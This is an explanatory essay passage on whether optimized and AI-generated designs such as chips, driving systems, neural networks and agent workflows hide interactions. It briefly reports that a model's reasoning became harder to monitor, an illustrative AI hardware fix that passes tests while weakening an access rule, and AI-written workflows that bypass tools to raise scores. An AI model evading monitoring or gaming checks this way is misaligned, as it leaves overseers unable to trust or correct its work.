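OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has said he doesn't think any of the optimizations were beyond human designers. In Briefly's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI's tech found chip optimizations*, he describes experts responding to a change with "Yeah, this was on my list", although they would have needed another month to get to it. By his account, the models saved time and, like the language-model searches in the previous section, didn't produce anything as strange as Thompson's circuit.

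Brockman has an interest in the chip's reputation, and he was describing the optimizations OpenAI had at the time. Richard Ho, the company's head of hardware, said in *This is how AI should be used* (Tom's Hardware) that the models improved enormously between November 2025 and tape-out. Some of the later models could work directly in Verilog, according to Infobae, and OpenAI hasn't disclosed which internal models did which tasks. An expert can also recognize the idea behind a change without tracing its effects on the rest of the circuit.

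OpenAI used the industry's standard tools for sign-off, the final approval before tape-out. Ho told Tom's Hardware that there is "no real alternative today". Sign-off tests include timing analysis and signal integrity analysis, which checks whether signals stay clean enough to read. The work before sign-off relied more on AI. According to Futurum Group's *Jalapeño in Nine Months*, Ho's team started "hundreds" of agents to run verification, fix timing problems and reduce area.

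The design passed these checks but may still have been far from its best, since a later revision of the chip reportedly delivers up to 25 percent more performance per watt. Tom's Hardware suggests the original may have contained design oversights but couldn't tell whether people or AI had made them.

#### A predictable chip for AI programmers

OpenAI says it also designed Jalapeño to be a "clear, predictable programming target for both humans and AI". Programs keep data in local memory, specify when to move it, and synchronize at predictable points. These features concern how programmers use the chip and don't mean that a person can easily read its multipliers.

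According to Tom's Hardware, the chip has 64 core slices, each with its own slice of memory, which avoids the conflicts of a shared memory system. A separate network carries less common traffic, such as requests for data in distant memory. This separation lets an engineer predict how long a slice will wait for its own data without knowing what the other 63 are doing.

OpenAI's stated reason for this structure is that it makes parallel programming manageable for AI. For selected blocks of one language model, AI-written programs ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as those written by human experts. A company that wants AI to program its chips therefore has a reason to keep the interfaces clean, even if AI also makes the circuits behind them denser.

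### Starting again from the specification

In November 2026, OpenAI described using its models on other designs, including circuits from the chip company AMD and processor cores for RISC-V, an open instruction set. By rewriting RTL code, the models improved a combined measure of power, performance and area by up to 14 percent for circuits in AMD's upcoming flagship graphics chip, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA*.

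In a separate test, models had to increase the throughput of two small cores, PicoRV32 and Ibex, without knowing which programs the cores would run. A design scored zero if it didn't work or took up more than 16 times the original area, and the best designs scored 1. With such a generous limit, models have little reason to strip out logic. Under the reported rules, they also get no credit for readable code or protection against faults, so the more likely problem is bulk that nobody removes, as with the coding agents.

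The models got better results when they redesigned the cores from the specification than when they improved existing code. A redesigned core is harder to verify because it may have different registers and take a different number of clock cycles per instruction. Engineers can't compare it with the old core piece by piece, so they have to check it against the rules of the instruction set. The old code may also contain protections that someone added after a failure but never wrote into the specification. If a model edits the old code, a reviewer can see and question the deletion of a protection, but a model that starts from the specification can leave it out without any visible deletion.

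### Whether proof can replace understanding

For a multiplier, proving the design correct is arguably better than understanding it. The specification is one line (the output equals a times b), but a fast 32-bit multiplier has thousands of gates. An engineer who understands the design can still overlook a wrong connection, while a completed proof covers every input. For decades, chip companies have relied on netlists that nobody reads, so requiring people to understand every gate would exclude nearly all modern chips.

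Proof is less useful for a whole processor, because the specification is long and leaves things out. It is also less useful once a chip has failed. If one server in a thousand occasionally returns a wrong result, engineers have to work out the cause, perhaps a register that flips when a neighboring circuit heats up. The proof relied on the assumption that this wouldn't happen, so it doesn't help them find the fault. Engineers who plan to change the circuit also need to understand it, or else they have to prove everything again after each attempt. The same limits apply to the radio circuits in an earlier section, which were measured only under selected conditions.

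Another problem is that an AI that writes both the design and the checks can make the same mistake in both. Suppose a designer has a 5 percent chance of misreading a particular requirement. If someone else writes the check and independently has the same chance of the same misreading, the error goes undetected in 0.25 percent of cases. If one model does both jobs and repeats its misreading 80 percent of the time, the error goes undetected in 4 percent of cases, or 16 times as often. People can also misread an ambiguous sentence in the same way, but two copies of one model probably share more mistakes.

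Architect Labs says its AI systems designed and verified the Frostbite processor, and that its agents also wrote the specification. Tom's Hardware reports that the agents used the company's own language, which translates into Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. Lean can catch contradictions and gaps that are easy to miss in English. But if the agents misunderstood what the processor was supposed to do, the design could match the specification and still be wrong. The agents' first description was a 141-page document in English, which the company deleted after the first RTL version because many of its numbers were physically unrealistic. The inaccurate document could have misled an inspector, but a corrected one would have been useful.

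Architect Labs did keep some of its performance tests separate. Frostbite delivered 6.02 times the performance per watt of an unnamed comparison processor on the 10 workloads used to tune the design, but 3.83 times on 15 workloads held back until the final evaluation. These results are simulated because nobody has manufactured the chip, but the gap shows why it helps to keep some tests away from the designer. Engineers could do the same for correctness by having a separate team write some of the tests without seeing the design.

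Jalapeño's sign-off tools provided some of this independence, because they came from the standard industry flow and not from OpenAI's models. But a timing tool checks a chip only against the clock speed and exceptions that someone gives it, and an equivalence checker needs someone to choose the reference design. If agents also supply these inputs, a person should review them, because they are far shorter than the chip's logic and a mistake in them can let a faulty design pass.

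## AI systems whose parts are optimized together

Optimization also produces the neural networks that run on chips like Jalapeño. Training adjusts a network's weights, which set how strongly its units affect one another, to reduce an error score called the loss. This is numerical search, even when the result is a language model that later works as an agent.

### What end-to-end training does to intermediate results

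Suppose a driving system has two stages. Perception turns a camera image x into an intermediate result z, and planning turns z into a path for the car. Engineers can train the stages separately and score perception on whether z describes the surrounding traffic correctly. In end-to-end training, they score the final path and adjust both stages together:

minimize L(D(P(x)), y) over the weights of P and D

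Here P is perception, D is planning, y is the path a good driver took, and L measures how far the system's path is from y. The training program works backward from the system's path, first through planning and then through perception, to calculate how a small change in each weight would affect L.

This loss doesn't depend on whether a person can read z. For example, perception might report that the car ahead is 20 meters away and moving at 4 meters per second. Another version might report the sum and difference of those numbers, 24 and 16, and its planner could recover the originals by simple arithmetic. Both versions produce the same path and the same loss. More generally, for any reversible scrambling T,

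D(T⁻¹(T(P(x)))) = D(P(x))

A person could understand very few of the possible scramblings, so training is unlikely to produce a readable z unless the engineers explicitly train for one.

Requiring z to be readable can also worsen performance, as any fixed interface can. For example, a list of objects with positions and speeds may leave out which way a pedestrian is facing. Waymo co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov makes this argument in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, saying that nobody can list a set of variables sufficient for good driving.

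A language model's written reasoning is another intermediate result that people can read. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that this reasoning was harder to monitor in GPT-6 Astra.

### Driving systems with and without readable stages

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes the traditional driving system as a chain of modules. Perception locates objects and estimates their speeds, and prediction forecasts their movements over the next several seconds. Planning then chooses a path, and control turns that path into steering, throttle and braking. Engineers can debug or replace one module at a time.

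The interfaces between these modules also cause problems. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that a perception team may improve a detection score that has little to do with good planning, while the planner may receive late or simplified information. Tesla's AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, said the company used to prefer modular code because it was "so much easier to debug", but found human values hard to write into it. Tesla replaced that code with an end-to-end system.

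It isn't clear which approach drives better. Guan and colleagues warn that results from different kinds of tests aren't comparable. Many tests compare the system's path with a recorded human one, so they can't measure whether the system would recover from its own mistakes. Waymo has found that purely end-to-end systems don't meet its safety standard, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), while Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are developing such systems. Axios adds that the standards Waymo recommends also favor Waymo. Waymo (2026) estimates that at least 841 people avoided injury over its 270 million driverless miles, compared with human drivers, but this doesn't show how much the system's structure contributed.

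#### Finding the cause of a failure

*Hierarchical Fault Localization for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a real bug in Apollo, Baidu's modular driving system. The planner kept a car behind a nearly stationary vehicle it should have overtaken, because the prediction module had wrongly forecast that the vehicle would get in the way. The forecast was a readable path, so an engineer could compare it with what the vehicle actually did.

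That comparison identified the prediction module but not which of its more than 29,000 lines of code were faulty. The error was in a filter that removed valid forecasts for nearby vehicles. Zheng and colleagues built a tool that uses language models to compare each part of the code with its documented purpose. The tool ranked the faulty class (a unit of code) among the five most likely locations for 77.8 percent of real bugs.

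Faults can be hard to trace even when a system's stages are readable. *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Shaw, Pennada and colleagues, 2026) points out that a module may run thousands of times in one test, and that each output affects what the sensors detect next. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026) cites a study of 221 bugs in seven robotics systems, in which failures often involved several components even when the repair changed only one file.

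Shaw and colleagues left end-to-end systems out of their study, partly because many debugging methods need access to separate modules. *CorrectAD* (2025) diagnoses collisions without such access by giving an AI model the planned path and video of the collision from six viewpoints. The model then decides whether the cause lay in the foreground, the background or the weather. Engineers can learn from this which situations the system handles badly, but not which part of it is at fault.

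#### Hybrid designs

A system trained end-to-end can still have modules, as Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov told an interviewer. Engineers can also train a network to produce outputs that people can read, such as a map of nearby objects, alongside its driving path. Guan and colleagues distinguish systems that use these outputs only in training from those that keep producing them on the road. Only the second kind directly helps someone inspecting the finished car, but producing the outputs on the road can add delay and require extra calibration.

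Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a system whose modules are trained end to end and exchange learned data that people can't read directly. The system also produces readable lists of objects and road features, which lets engineers test whether its perception has found everything it should. A separate layer checks each proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws before the car follows it.

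Like the radio and photonic components, this design has unreadable internals but clean interfaces. A path is easier to check than a steering command, because a program can test whether the path leaves the road or hits something. But a correct object list doesn't prove that the planner used it, since the planner also receives the unreadable data. The validation layer may also miss the same things as the system it checks. If both rely on the same perception module and that module misses a pedestrian, the layer could approve a path that hits the pedestrian.

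Waymo now divides its system into fewer, larger models. Its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes the industry's early collections of small, specialized models as "modular spaghetti" that becomes impossible to maintain at scale.

Making a network more interpretable may not always reduce its performance. *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a training method that pushes a driving network's learned features to differ from one another. The resulting network was easier to interpret and committed fewer infractions in a simulator, although simulator results are weaker evidence than results from real roads.

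### Why one unit can have several jobs

Even inside a single module, a network's units rarely have one clear purpose each. One proposed explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units by giving each feature its own pattern of activity. For example, two units can represent three features of a computer program:

| Feature present | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
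| Quotation mark | 1 | 0 |
| Open bracket | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Variable name | −0.5 | −0.87 |

To detect a feature, the next layer multiplies the two units' values by the numbers in that feature's row and adds the results. If only a quotation mark is present, its score is 1 and the other two scores are −0.5. The network sets negative scores to zero, so it detects only the quotation mark.

If a quotation mark and a bracket appear together, their patterns partly cancel and each score falls to 0.5. But if each feature is independently present 1 percent of the time, two or more coincide in only about 0.03 percent of cases. The network therefore gains a third detector with almost no interference. Like the chemical plant that reuses waste heat, it saves resources by making its parts interact. Unit 1 now responds to all three features, so an inspector can't describe it with a single label.

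Connections can also serve several functions. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) notes that one weight can take part in many circuits (parts of a network that perform particular tasks) and contribute differently to each.

### Removing most of a network's connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tested whether a network with few connections would be easier to understand. They trained small language models on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in each part of the model to zero. They began with every connection in place and gradually kept fewer, until the sparsest models had about one nonzero weight in 1,000.

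To measure how easy the models were to understand, Gao and colleagues used 20 simple tasks, such as choosing a single or double quotation mark to close a piece of text. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of nodes (units and their points of input and output) that still performed well. They held every other node at its average value, much as Thompson held cells constant in his evolved circuit. They then counted the connections among the remaining nodes and took the geometric mean across tasks.

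The sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary, dense models that predicted code equally well. Part of this difference arises because size is measured by counting connections, and ten units that feed ten others have 100 connections in a dense model but may have only a few in a sparse one. An inspector still has less to trace in the smaller circuits. Disabling only the nodes in a circuit severely reduced performance on its task, which confirms that the model depended on them.

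#### Using a circuit to predict a failure

The circuit for closing quotation marks had 12 nodes and 9 connections. Another circuit determined whether to close a list with one bracket or two by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. Suppose it outputs two brackets when the average is above 0.15. Two open brackets in 10 tokens (short pieces of text) average 0.2, so the circuit correctly outputs two. In 40 tokens, the average falls to 0.05, and the circuit incorrectly outputs only one.

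The researchers used their understanding of this mechanism to predict that the model would fail on long lists, and it did. Similarly capable dense models failed in the same way. Inspectability should make such predictions possible. But interpreting each circuit took a researcher about a day, and the researchers had picked tasks that looked simple.

#### The cost in capability

With the total number of weights held fixed, removing more connections made the models less capable. Larger models with the same number of nonzero weights were more capable and had smaller circuits. But sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of similar capability. Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models.

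Penalizing connections improved the small evolved networks described earlier, so sparsity doesn't always hurt performance, but their task was much simpler than predicting code. In the sparse language models, concepts involved in harder tasks were still spread over several nodes that also did other work. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* reports that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights can be explained individually, far more than in dense models. An inspector would still have to work out how the weights act together.

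### Automated design of agent workflows

Language-model agents have a similar problem at a larger scale, because each word a model writes can depend on everything before it. *Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems* (Kumar, Lei and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent's work among "pseudo-tools", which are separate calls to a language model that each receive only the information needed for one step. Each pseudo-tool has an interface that specifies its input and output types and describes its job in plain English. Developers can replace the model behind an interface with a cheaper one, or with ordinary code, without changing the rest of the agent.

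The team built agents for 19 benchmarks in areas such as finance, medicine and planning. In a fixed workflow, a program sets the order of the steps, while in a dynamic one the model chooses each step as it goes. With the same tools, fixed workflows averaged 64 percent and dynamic ones 56 percent, and the fixed workflows scored higher on 12 of the 19 benchmarks. Fixed workflows cost $0.70 per 100 tasks, compared with $1.66 for dynamic ones.

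Kumar and colleagues then automated the design work on eight of the benchmarks. One method turned reasoning steps that recurred in earlier runs into new pseudo-tools. Another had a stronger model read a workflow's code and failures, propose changes, and keep those that improved the score.

| Workflow | Tools designed by | Average score | Cost per 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, written by people | People | 55% | $0.49 |
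| Dynamic | People | 44% | $1.15 |
| Dynamic | AI | 54% | $11.17 |
| Fixed, written by AI | People | 69% | $0.37 |
| Fixed, written by AI | AI | 76% | $0.73 |

Modules made the automated search easier because it could change one part at a time and reuse a step's saved result whenever another candidate ran the same step on the same input. This reuse cut the cost of some searches by up to a factor of eight. But the main experiments don't test the same learning methods on agents without modules, so they can't show how much of the improvement came from modularity.

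The best result also depends heavily on two planning benchmarks, where the AI-written workflows made no language-model calls and scored 100 percent, while the human workflows scored 37 and 21 percent. Without those benchmarks, the average gain shrinks from more than 20 percentage points to about 5. These AI-written workflows' scores also come from their best round of improvement, so the optimizer's curse may inflate them.

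On three benchmarks, the learning methods produced ordinary programs that did not use the tools. These programs, sometimes hundreds of steps long, extracted data from the question and searched for an answer. Most worked well on new examples, but Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that bypassing the tools can defeat the goal of interpretability. The modular framework let the search use the modules but did not require it, and the score measured only correct answers.

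### Reusing generated components

A clean interface makes a component easy to reuse, along with any flaw inside it. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) reviews how problems might persist as AI systems build on their own earlier work. In one example, an AI's repair to a piece of hardware code passes functional simulation but weakens a rule about who may access certain data. Later designs that reuse the module inherit the weakness. The example is an illustration, and the paper doesn't measure how often this happens.

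The risk of an undetected flaw grows with the number of reused parts. If each generated component independently has a 1 percent chance of containing such a flaw, a design that uses 50 of them has about a 40 percent chance of containing at least one. Components from the same AI system may share flaws, which would make flaws less likely in some designs but more widespread when they occur.

Reusing a component can also remove it from the conditions that made it safe. Gong and colleagues describe agents that save a successful method as a general skill but leave out the circumstances in which it worked. A later agent receives the method without a warning about its limits, which an inspector would need. A component that passed its own security test may become unsafe when engineers connect it to a different system.

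The review recommends recording each component's version, where later designs reuse it, and which security checks it has passed. Engineers who find a flaw can then identify other designs that might contain it. They still have to test those designs, because a shared component shows only how a flaw could have spread. Tracing becomes harder if an AI has rewritten the component, since the new version may no longer resemble the recorded one.

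## Whether optimized designs contain more hidden interactions

A design that has lost its margins or interfaces may be harder to check, but it doesn't necessarily contain more hidden interactions. Roughly,

hidden interactions = N × s × (1 − d)

where N is the number of combinations of parts that could interact, s is the share that really do, and d is the share of those that people discover. Removing an interface raises N. Whether the design then has more hidden interactions also depends on s and d.

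### Counting the combinations

Suppose a design has 20 parts, each of which could affect any other. An inspector has to check 190 pairs of parts and 1,140 groups of three. If the designer seals the parts into four modules of five, the inspector has to check only 46 pairs (10 pairs of parts in each module, plus 6 pairs of modules) and 44 groups of three (10 groups of parts in each module, plus 4 groups of modules).

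| Combinations to check | 20 parts, no boundaries | 20 parts in four sealed modules | 10 parts, no boundaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 190 | 46 | 45 |
| Groups of three | 1,140 | 44 | 120 |
| Groups of four | 4,845 | 21 | 210 |

Larger groups matter because accidents can involve several failures at once. Perrow counted four at Three Mile Island.

The right-hand column shows a leaner design with half the parts and no boundaries. It has about as many pairs as the modular design, but ten times as many groups of four. It would have to shrink to six parts to have no more groups of four than the modular design. An optimizer that merges parts therefore has to remove many parts to make up for the boundaries it removes.

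These counts assume that parts in different modules don't affect each other. The modular design has 150 pairs of parts in different modules, and the inspector checks none of these pairs individually. If the parts in 2 percent of the pairs affect each other through heat or vibration, the inspection plan will miss three interactions. A module boundary that doesn't block these effects can be worse than no boundary, because the inspector relies on it to decide which pairs to skip.

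Checking components in pairs can also miss a problem that involves three. In *On Emergent Misbehavior*, Rushby describes engineers who verify that components A and B together meet one requirement, and that A and C together meet another. If C then fails in a way that disturbs the link between A and B, the first requirement fails even though A and B both work correctly. For example, a faulty display might flood a shared data cable and delay a sensor's readings to a controller. Rushby says this is why the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies only complete airplanes and engines.

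Numerical optimization can raise d as well as N. The simulation used to shape a branching bracket covers the forces between all its branches, so few force interactions stay hidden. Engineers have to check separately for effects that the simulation leaves out, such as corrosion, and a design with more combinations gives them more to check.

### How far a change can spread

Software dependencies are easier to count than physical interactions, because a program can read them from the code. MacCormack, Rusnak and Baldwin (2005) used a measure called propagation cost, the share of a program's files that a change to an average file could affect, either directly or through other files. For n files,

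propagation cost = Σ V_ij / n²

where V_ij is 1 if file i depends on file j through a chain of any length, and 0 if it doesn't. Each file counts as depending on itself.

Suppose a program has 20 files in four modules of five, and every file depends on all the others in its module and on nothing outside it. A change can reach only the five files in its own module, so the propagation cost is 25 percent. If one file in the first module starts to depend on a file in the second, the propagation cost rises to 31 percent. Adding one dependency from the second module to the third and one from the third to the fourth raises it to 63 percent. One more, from the fourth module back to the first, raises it to 100 percent. The program still has only 84 of the 380 possible direct dependencies, but a change to any file could now affect every other file.

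*Exploring the Structure of Complex Software Designs* (2006), the published version of the paper, compared the Linux operating system with the Mozilla web browser. Linux was more modular than the first version of Mozilla. Mozilla's developers then redesigned the browser to increase its modularity, and the new version was significantly more modular than both its predecessor and Linux. As the 20-file example shows, cutting a few dependencies in the right places can make a large difference.

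Propagation cost measures how far a known kind of change could spread, not how many hidden interactions a design contains. It counts harmless and dangerous dependencies alike. It also leaves out effects that don't appear as dependencies in the code, such as one program slowing another by using up the processor's time. On the other hand, software can trace indirect dependencies automatically, so an inspector with the right tool would miss few of them even when propagation cost is high.

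A coding agent that splits long functions to lower its erosion score could raise propagation cost if the pieces end up in different modules and depend on one another.

### Designs tuned to expected hazards

Optimization could also lead to surprises because, as Carlson and Doyle argue in *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, optimized systems cope very well with the disturbances their designers expected but are extremely sensitive to design flaws and to disturbances nobody planned for.

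They illustrate this with a forest on a square grid, where each cell either holds a tree or is empty. A spark lands on one cell. If it hits a tree, the fire burns every tree connected to it through neighboring cells. The objective is the yield, the average share of cells that still hold trees afterward:

yield = share of cells planted − average share burned

In Carlson and Doyle's model of a forest on a grid, random planting gives the highest yield when trees fill about 59 percent of the cells. Beyond that density, most trees join one huge cluster, and a single spark can burn nearly all of it. A planned forest can be much denser because lines of empty cells act as firebreaks. Their simple planning program added one tree at a time, always in the cell that gave the highest expected yield. On a grid of 32 by 32 cells, it reached yields above 0.9.

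The optimized forest is more modular than the random one, with compact patches of trees and clear barriers between them. The barriers appear because the objective penalizes losses to fire, just as modules appeared in the evolution experiments because the objective penalized connections. The best layouts have many firebreaks where sparks are likely and large unbroken patches where sparks are rare.

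One misplaced tree can defeat a firebreak in an optimized forest. If it fills the gap between two patches of 100 trees, a spark that would have burned 100 trees now burns 201. In a random forest, one extra tree usually changes very little. Where the sparks land also matters, because when they fall evenly on a layout optimized for a bell-shaped pattern, large fires become more common than small ones.

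#### An example with 16 units of protection

Suppose a factory has 16 units of protection to divide among four hazards. The loss from each hazard, if it occurs, is one divided by the units assigned to it. The hazards have probabilities of 0.81, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.01. The designer has to

minimize Σ p_i / r_i, subject to Σ r_i = 16

where p_i is the probability of hazard i and r_i is the protection against it. The best solution makes protection proportional to the square root of the probability. The square roots are 0.9, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1, so the hazards get 9, 3, 3 and 1 units.

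| Allocation | Units for each hazard | Expected loss | Largest possible loss | Expected loss if all four are equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Optimized | 9, 3, 3, 1 | 0.16 | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| Risk-averse | 7.3, 3.5, 3.5, 1.7 | 0.17 | 0.59 | 0.32 |

The optimized allocation's expected loss is 36 percent lower than the even split's if the assumed probabilities are right, but 78 percent higher if all four hazards are equally likely. The even split becomes the better choice only if the designer's error is large. The true probabilities would have to be almost a third of the way from the assumed ones to equal ones, which would make the rarest hazard almost nine times as likely as the designer thought.

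The even split also offers no special protection against a fifth hazard that isn't on the list, whereas the unwritten margin in a thick piece of steel can help against loads that nobody thought of.

#### Criticisms of the theory

In the optimized allocation, a hazard that causes three times the loss is one-ninth as likely. This is a power law, which Carlson and Doyle argue optimization tends to produce. Very large losses are rare, but much more common than they would be under a bell curve.

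*Re-inventing Willis* shows that the theory has to assume at least two power laws to produce one. The factory example assumes one when it sets the loss at one divided by the protection. *Power laws and Self-Organized Criticality in Theory and Nature* (2013) also notes that the losses can follow other patterns with many large events, depending on the objective and the constraints. These objections don't weaken the argument about safety much, because Carlson and Doyle themselves consider the power law the least important feature of such systems.

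A more practical objection is that the large losses depend on what the designer chose to minimize. In *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, Newman and Girvan extended the forest model to a designer who is especially averse to large fires, and disastrous fires became far less frequent. The last row of the factory table shows a similar effect for a designer who minimizes the average squared loss, which gives large losses more weight. The expected loss rises by only about 5 percent, while the largest possible loss falls by about 40 percent. Carlson and Doyle suggest the simpler approach of planting somewhat fewer trees than would maximize yield.

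The forest model is also a weak basis for conclusions about engineering. Carlson and Doyle say that it is "emphatically not meant to realistically represent any specific system". They compare optimized forests with random ones, but the alternative to an AI design is usually a human design, which may also have carefully placed barriers that keep failures from spreading. At the same density, the average fire is much smaller in the optimized forest than in the random one.

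The failures in the model aren't quite hidden interactions either, because it is well known that fire crosses a gap in a firebreak. What people don't know is that the gap exists, or that sparks have started to land somewhere else. The theory therefore supports the claim that optimized designs are sensitive to wrong assumptions, as the optimized tube was to small flaws in its shape. It gives less support to the claim that they contain more hidden interactions.

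However, Carlson and Doyle explain why such sensitivity can stay hidden for a long time. A well-designed system behaves simply in normal use, so people underestimate how much that simple behavior depends on details. For example, water in a rough, twisting pipe becomes turbulent at a certain Reynolds number, a measure that rises with speed and pipe width. In a straight, smooth pipe, water can flow without turbulence at more than 100 times that number. The smooth pipe carries much more water at the same pressure, but slight roughness or vibration can make the flow turbulent. An inspector who tested only the rough pipe would have no reason to suspect that vibration matters.

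Carlson and Doyle turn this into a test that inspectors could use. If small rearrangements or slightly different conditions radically change how a system behaves, the system is probably highly optimized. Inspectors could run the test without an explanation of how the design works, but it would reveal only sensitivities to the changes they think to try.

### When backups cause accidents

Removing parts, even those added for safety, can also remove hidden interactions. In 1966, a piece of zirconium broke off inside the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan and blocked the flow of coolant, and the core partly melted. Engineers had installed the piece as an extra safety feature, according to *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011).

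Perrow argued that backups can complicate a system so much that they cause accidents. Downer (2009), in *When Failure is an Option*, examines how this happens in aviation. A backup usually needs other equipment to detect a failure and respond to it. When an airliner's engine fails, for example, an electronic system may have to cut the fuel, adjust the rudder and compensate for the lost thrust. Each of these functions can fail too. Engineers can't back up all this equipment, because the new backups would also need equipment to manage them.

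A backup may also fail for the same reason as the part it replaces. In 1996, the guidance computer of the European rocket Ariane 5 produced a number too large for it to handle and shut down. The identical backup computer did the same within milliseconds, and the rocket broke up. Maintenance can also link parts that have no physical connection. On one Lockheed L-1011, the same staff serviced all three engines and left out the same oil seals on each.

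Engineers often assume that backups fail independently, because this lets them show reliability too high for any practical test to confirm. If a part fails on one flight in 10,000, two independent parts both fail on one flight in 100 million. But if one failure in 100 has a cause that disables both parts, both fail on about one flight in a million, roughly 100 times as often as calculated.

Confidence in backups can also mislead people during an emergency. In 1982, volcanic ash stopped all four engines of a British Airways Boeing 747 near Jakarta. Downer reports that the industry considered losing all four engines so unlikely that it had taught pilots to treat signs of it as an instrument fault. The engines restarted after the airplane glided out of the ash.

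#### Two engines or four

A failing part can damage the parts around it. In 1989, the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 exploded, and fragments cut all three of its redundant hydraulic systems. The two remaining engines provided enough thrust, but the crew could barely control the plane.

Downer uses a deliberately extreme example to show that extra engines can make an airplane less safe. Suppose each engine has a 10 percent chance of failing on a flight, and one failure in ten is an explosion that destroys the airplane. The airplane can fly on one engine.

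| Share of engine failures that explode | Risk of losing the airplane, two engines | Risk of losing the airplane, four engines |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 2.8% | 3.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 1.2% | 0.4% |

Two engines are safer than four with the first row's figures, because four engines give twice as many chances of an explosion. If only one failure in 100 is an explosion, four are safer. Boeing made a similar argument for giving its 777 two engines, though with very different probabilities.

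#### Backups that change behavior

Backups can also affect how people behave. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many experts wanted more guards at US nuclear plants. Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that extra guards could make the plants less secure. He argued that several guards may fail from a common cause, that each may make less effort because others are on duty, and that managers who feel safer may take more risks. Ghaffarzadegan (2008) later tested these three arguments in *How a System Backfires*, using a simulation that supported two of them.

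Bunn, in *Thinking about how many guards will do the job*, replied that these arguments show only that the number of guards needs careful thought, not that adding guards has no substantial benefit. The same reply applies to backups in machines. A list of accidents caused by backups leaves out the flights that landed safely on a second engine after the first failed, because those rarely make the news.

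#### Safety without extra complexity

Dulac and colleagues agree with Perrow that redundancy adds complexity, but they think he overlooked other ways to make systems safer. Designers can replace a hazardous material, simplify the system or separate its parts. Air traffic control, for example, divides the sky into sectors and carefully controls how airplanes pass from one to the next. Controllers also keep airplanes far enough apart to leave time to correct a mistake before it causes a collision. In the formula, the sector boundaries and the extra distance reduce the number of possible interactions, so an optimizer that removed them would probably increase that number.

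Some safety devices add a part to a system but make its other parts less tightly connected. For a self-driving car that takes spoken instructions through a language model, Bianchi and colleagues suggest a screen where the user confirms each operation before the car carries it out. The screen can also fail, but it prevents a misheard instruction from going straight to the brakes.

### When a leaner design hides less

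The engine example leads to a rough rule about when a backup is worth having. Let p be the chance that one engine fails on a flight, and q the share of failures that destroy the airplane. If both are small, the risk with two engines is about

2pq + p²

The first term is the risk of an explosion, and the second is the risk that both engines fail. With four engines, the risk is about 4pq, since all four almost never fail together. The extra two engines therefore reduce the risk only if q is below about p/2.

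If one engine in ten fails on each flight, the extra pair helps as long as fewer than about 1 failure in 20 destroys the airplane. If engines fail only once in 10,000 flights, that limit drops to about 1 failure in 20,000. More reliable parts therefore strengthen the case for a leaner design. These limits assume that engines otherwise fail independently. A common cause such as volcanic ash further weakens the case for extra engines, because it can stop four engines as easily as two.

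An optimizer that doesn't model failures removes both useful and harmful backups, so its design may be safer or more dangerous. An optimizer with good estimates of p and q could choose the number of engines better than a designer who always adds a backup, but q is hard to estimate for a failure that nobody has seen.

The case for lean design also depends on what the optimizer removes. A standby pump needs sensors, valves and switching logic, so removing it eliminates many possible interactions. Extra thickness in a steel beam creates almost no interactions. It adds weight to the supports, but ordinary load calculations include that. Thinning the beam therefore reduces protection against unknown loads while barely simplifying the design. Much of what topology optimization and other weight-minimizing methods remove is extra material like this.

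Rushby points out that engineers often buy a standard component and use only some of its features, and that the unused features can behave in ways nobody planned for. A program that found and deleted them would reduce hidden interactions, but coding agents tend to leave in code that nobody needs.

Removing a boundary to save resources usually makes a design harder to inspect, because it creates new ways for parts to affect each other and may not reduce the number of parts. Rushby recommends strict partitions, which stop one program from writing into another's memory or taking all the processor's time. He cautions that software partitions don't stop parts from affecting each other physically. On Concorde, for example, debris from a burst tire could hit a fuel tank, although nothing in the airplane's control systems connected the two.

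### The record of failures

Accidents caused by hidden interactions in optimized, evolved or AI-generated designs would be the most direct evidence, but well-documented cases are very hard to find. None of the studies of optimized structures, evolved circuits, AI-designed chips or coding agents described earlier reports a serious accident of this kind. Either such accidents are rare, or people haven't recognized them or published accounts of them.

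The closest examples come from laboratory experiments, where researchers found the problems before they could hurt anyone. Thompson's evolved circuit depended on cells with no connected path to its output. Some fail-safe structures performed worse than ordinary ones when a branch broke between the simulated patches of damage. Agent-written functions handled unusual inputs differently from the human versions, and later changes to the code failed their tests. These examples show that automated design can produce hidden interactions, but not how often it does so in products.

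By contrast, the reactor, rocket and airplane accidents in this section all involved systems that people designed. People designed almost everything in service at the time, and investigators have had decades to study the failures, so these accidents don't show that human design is more dangerous.

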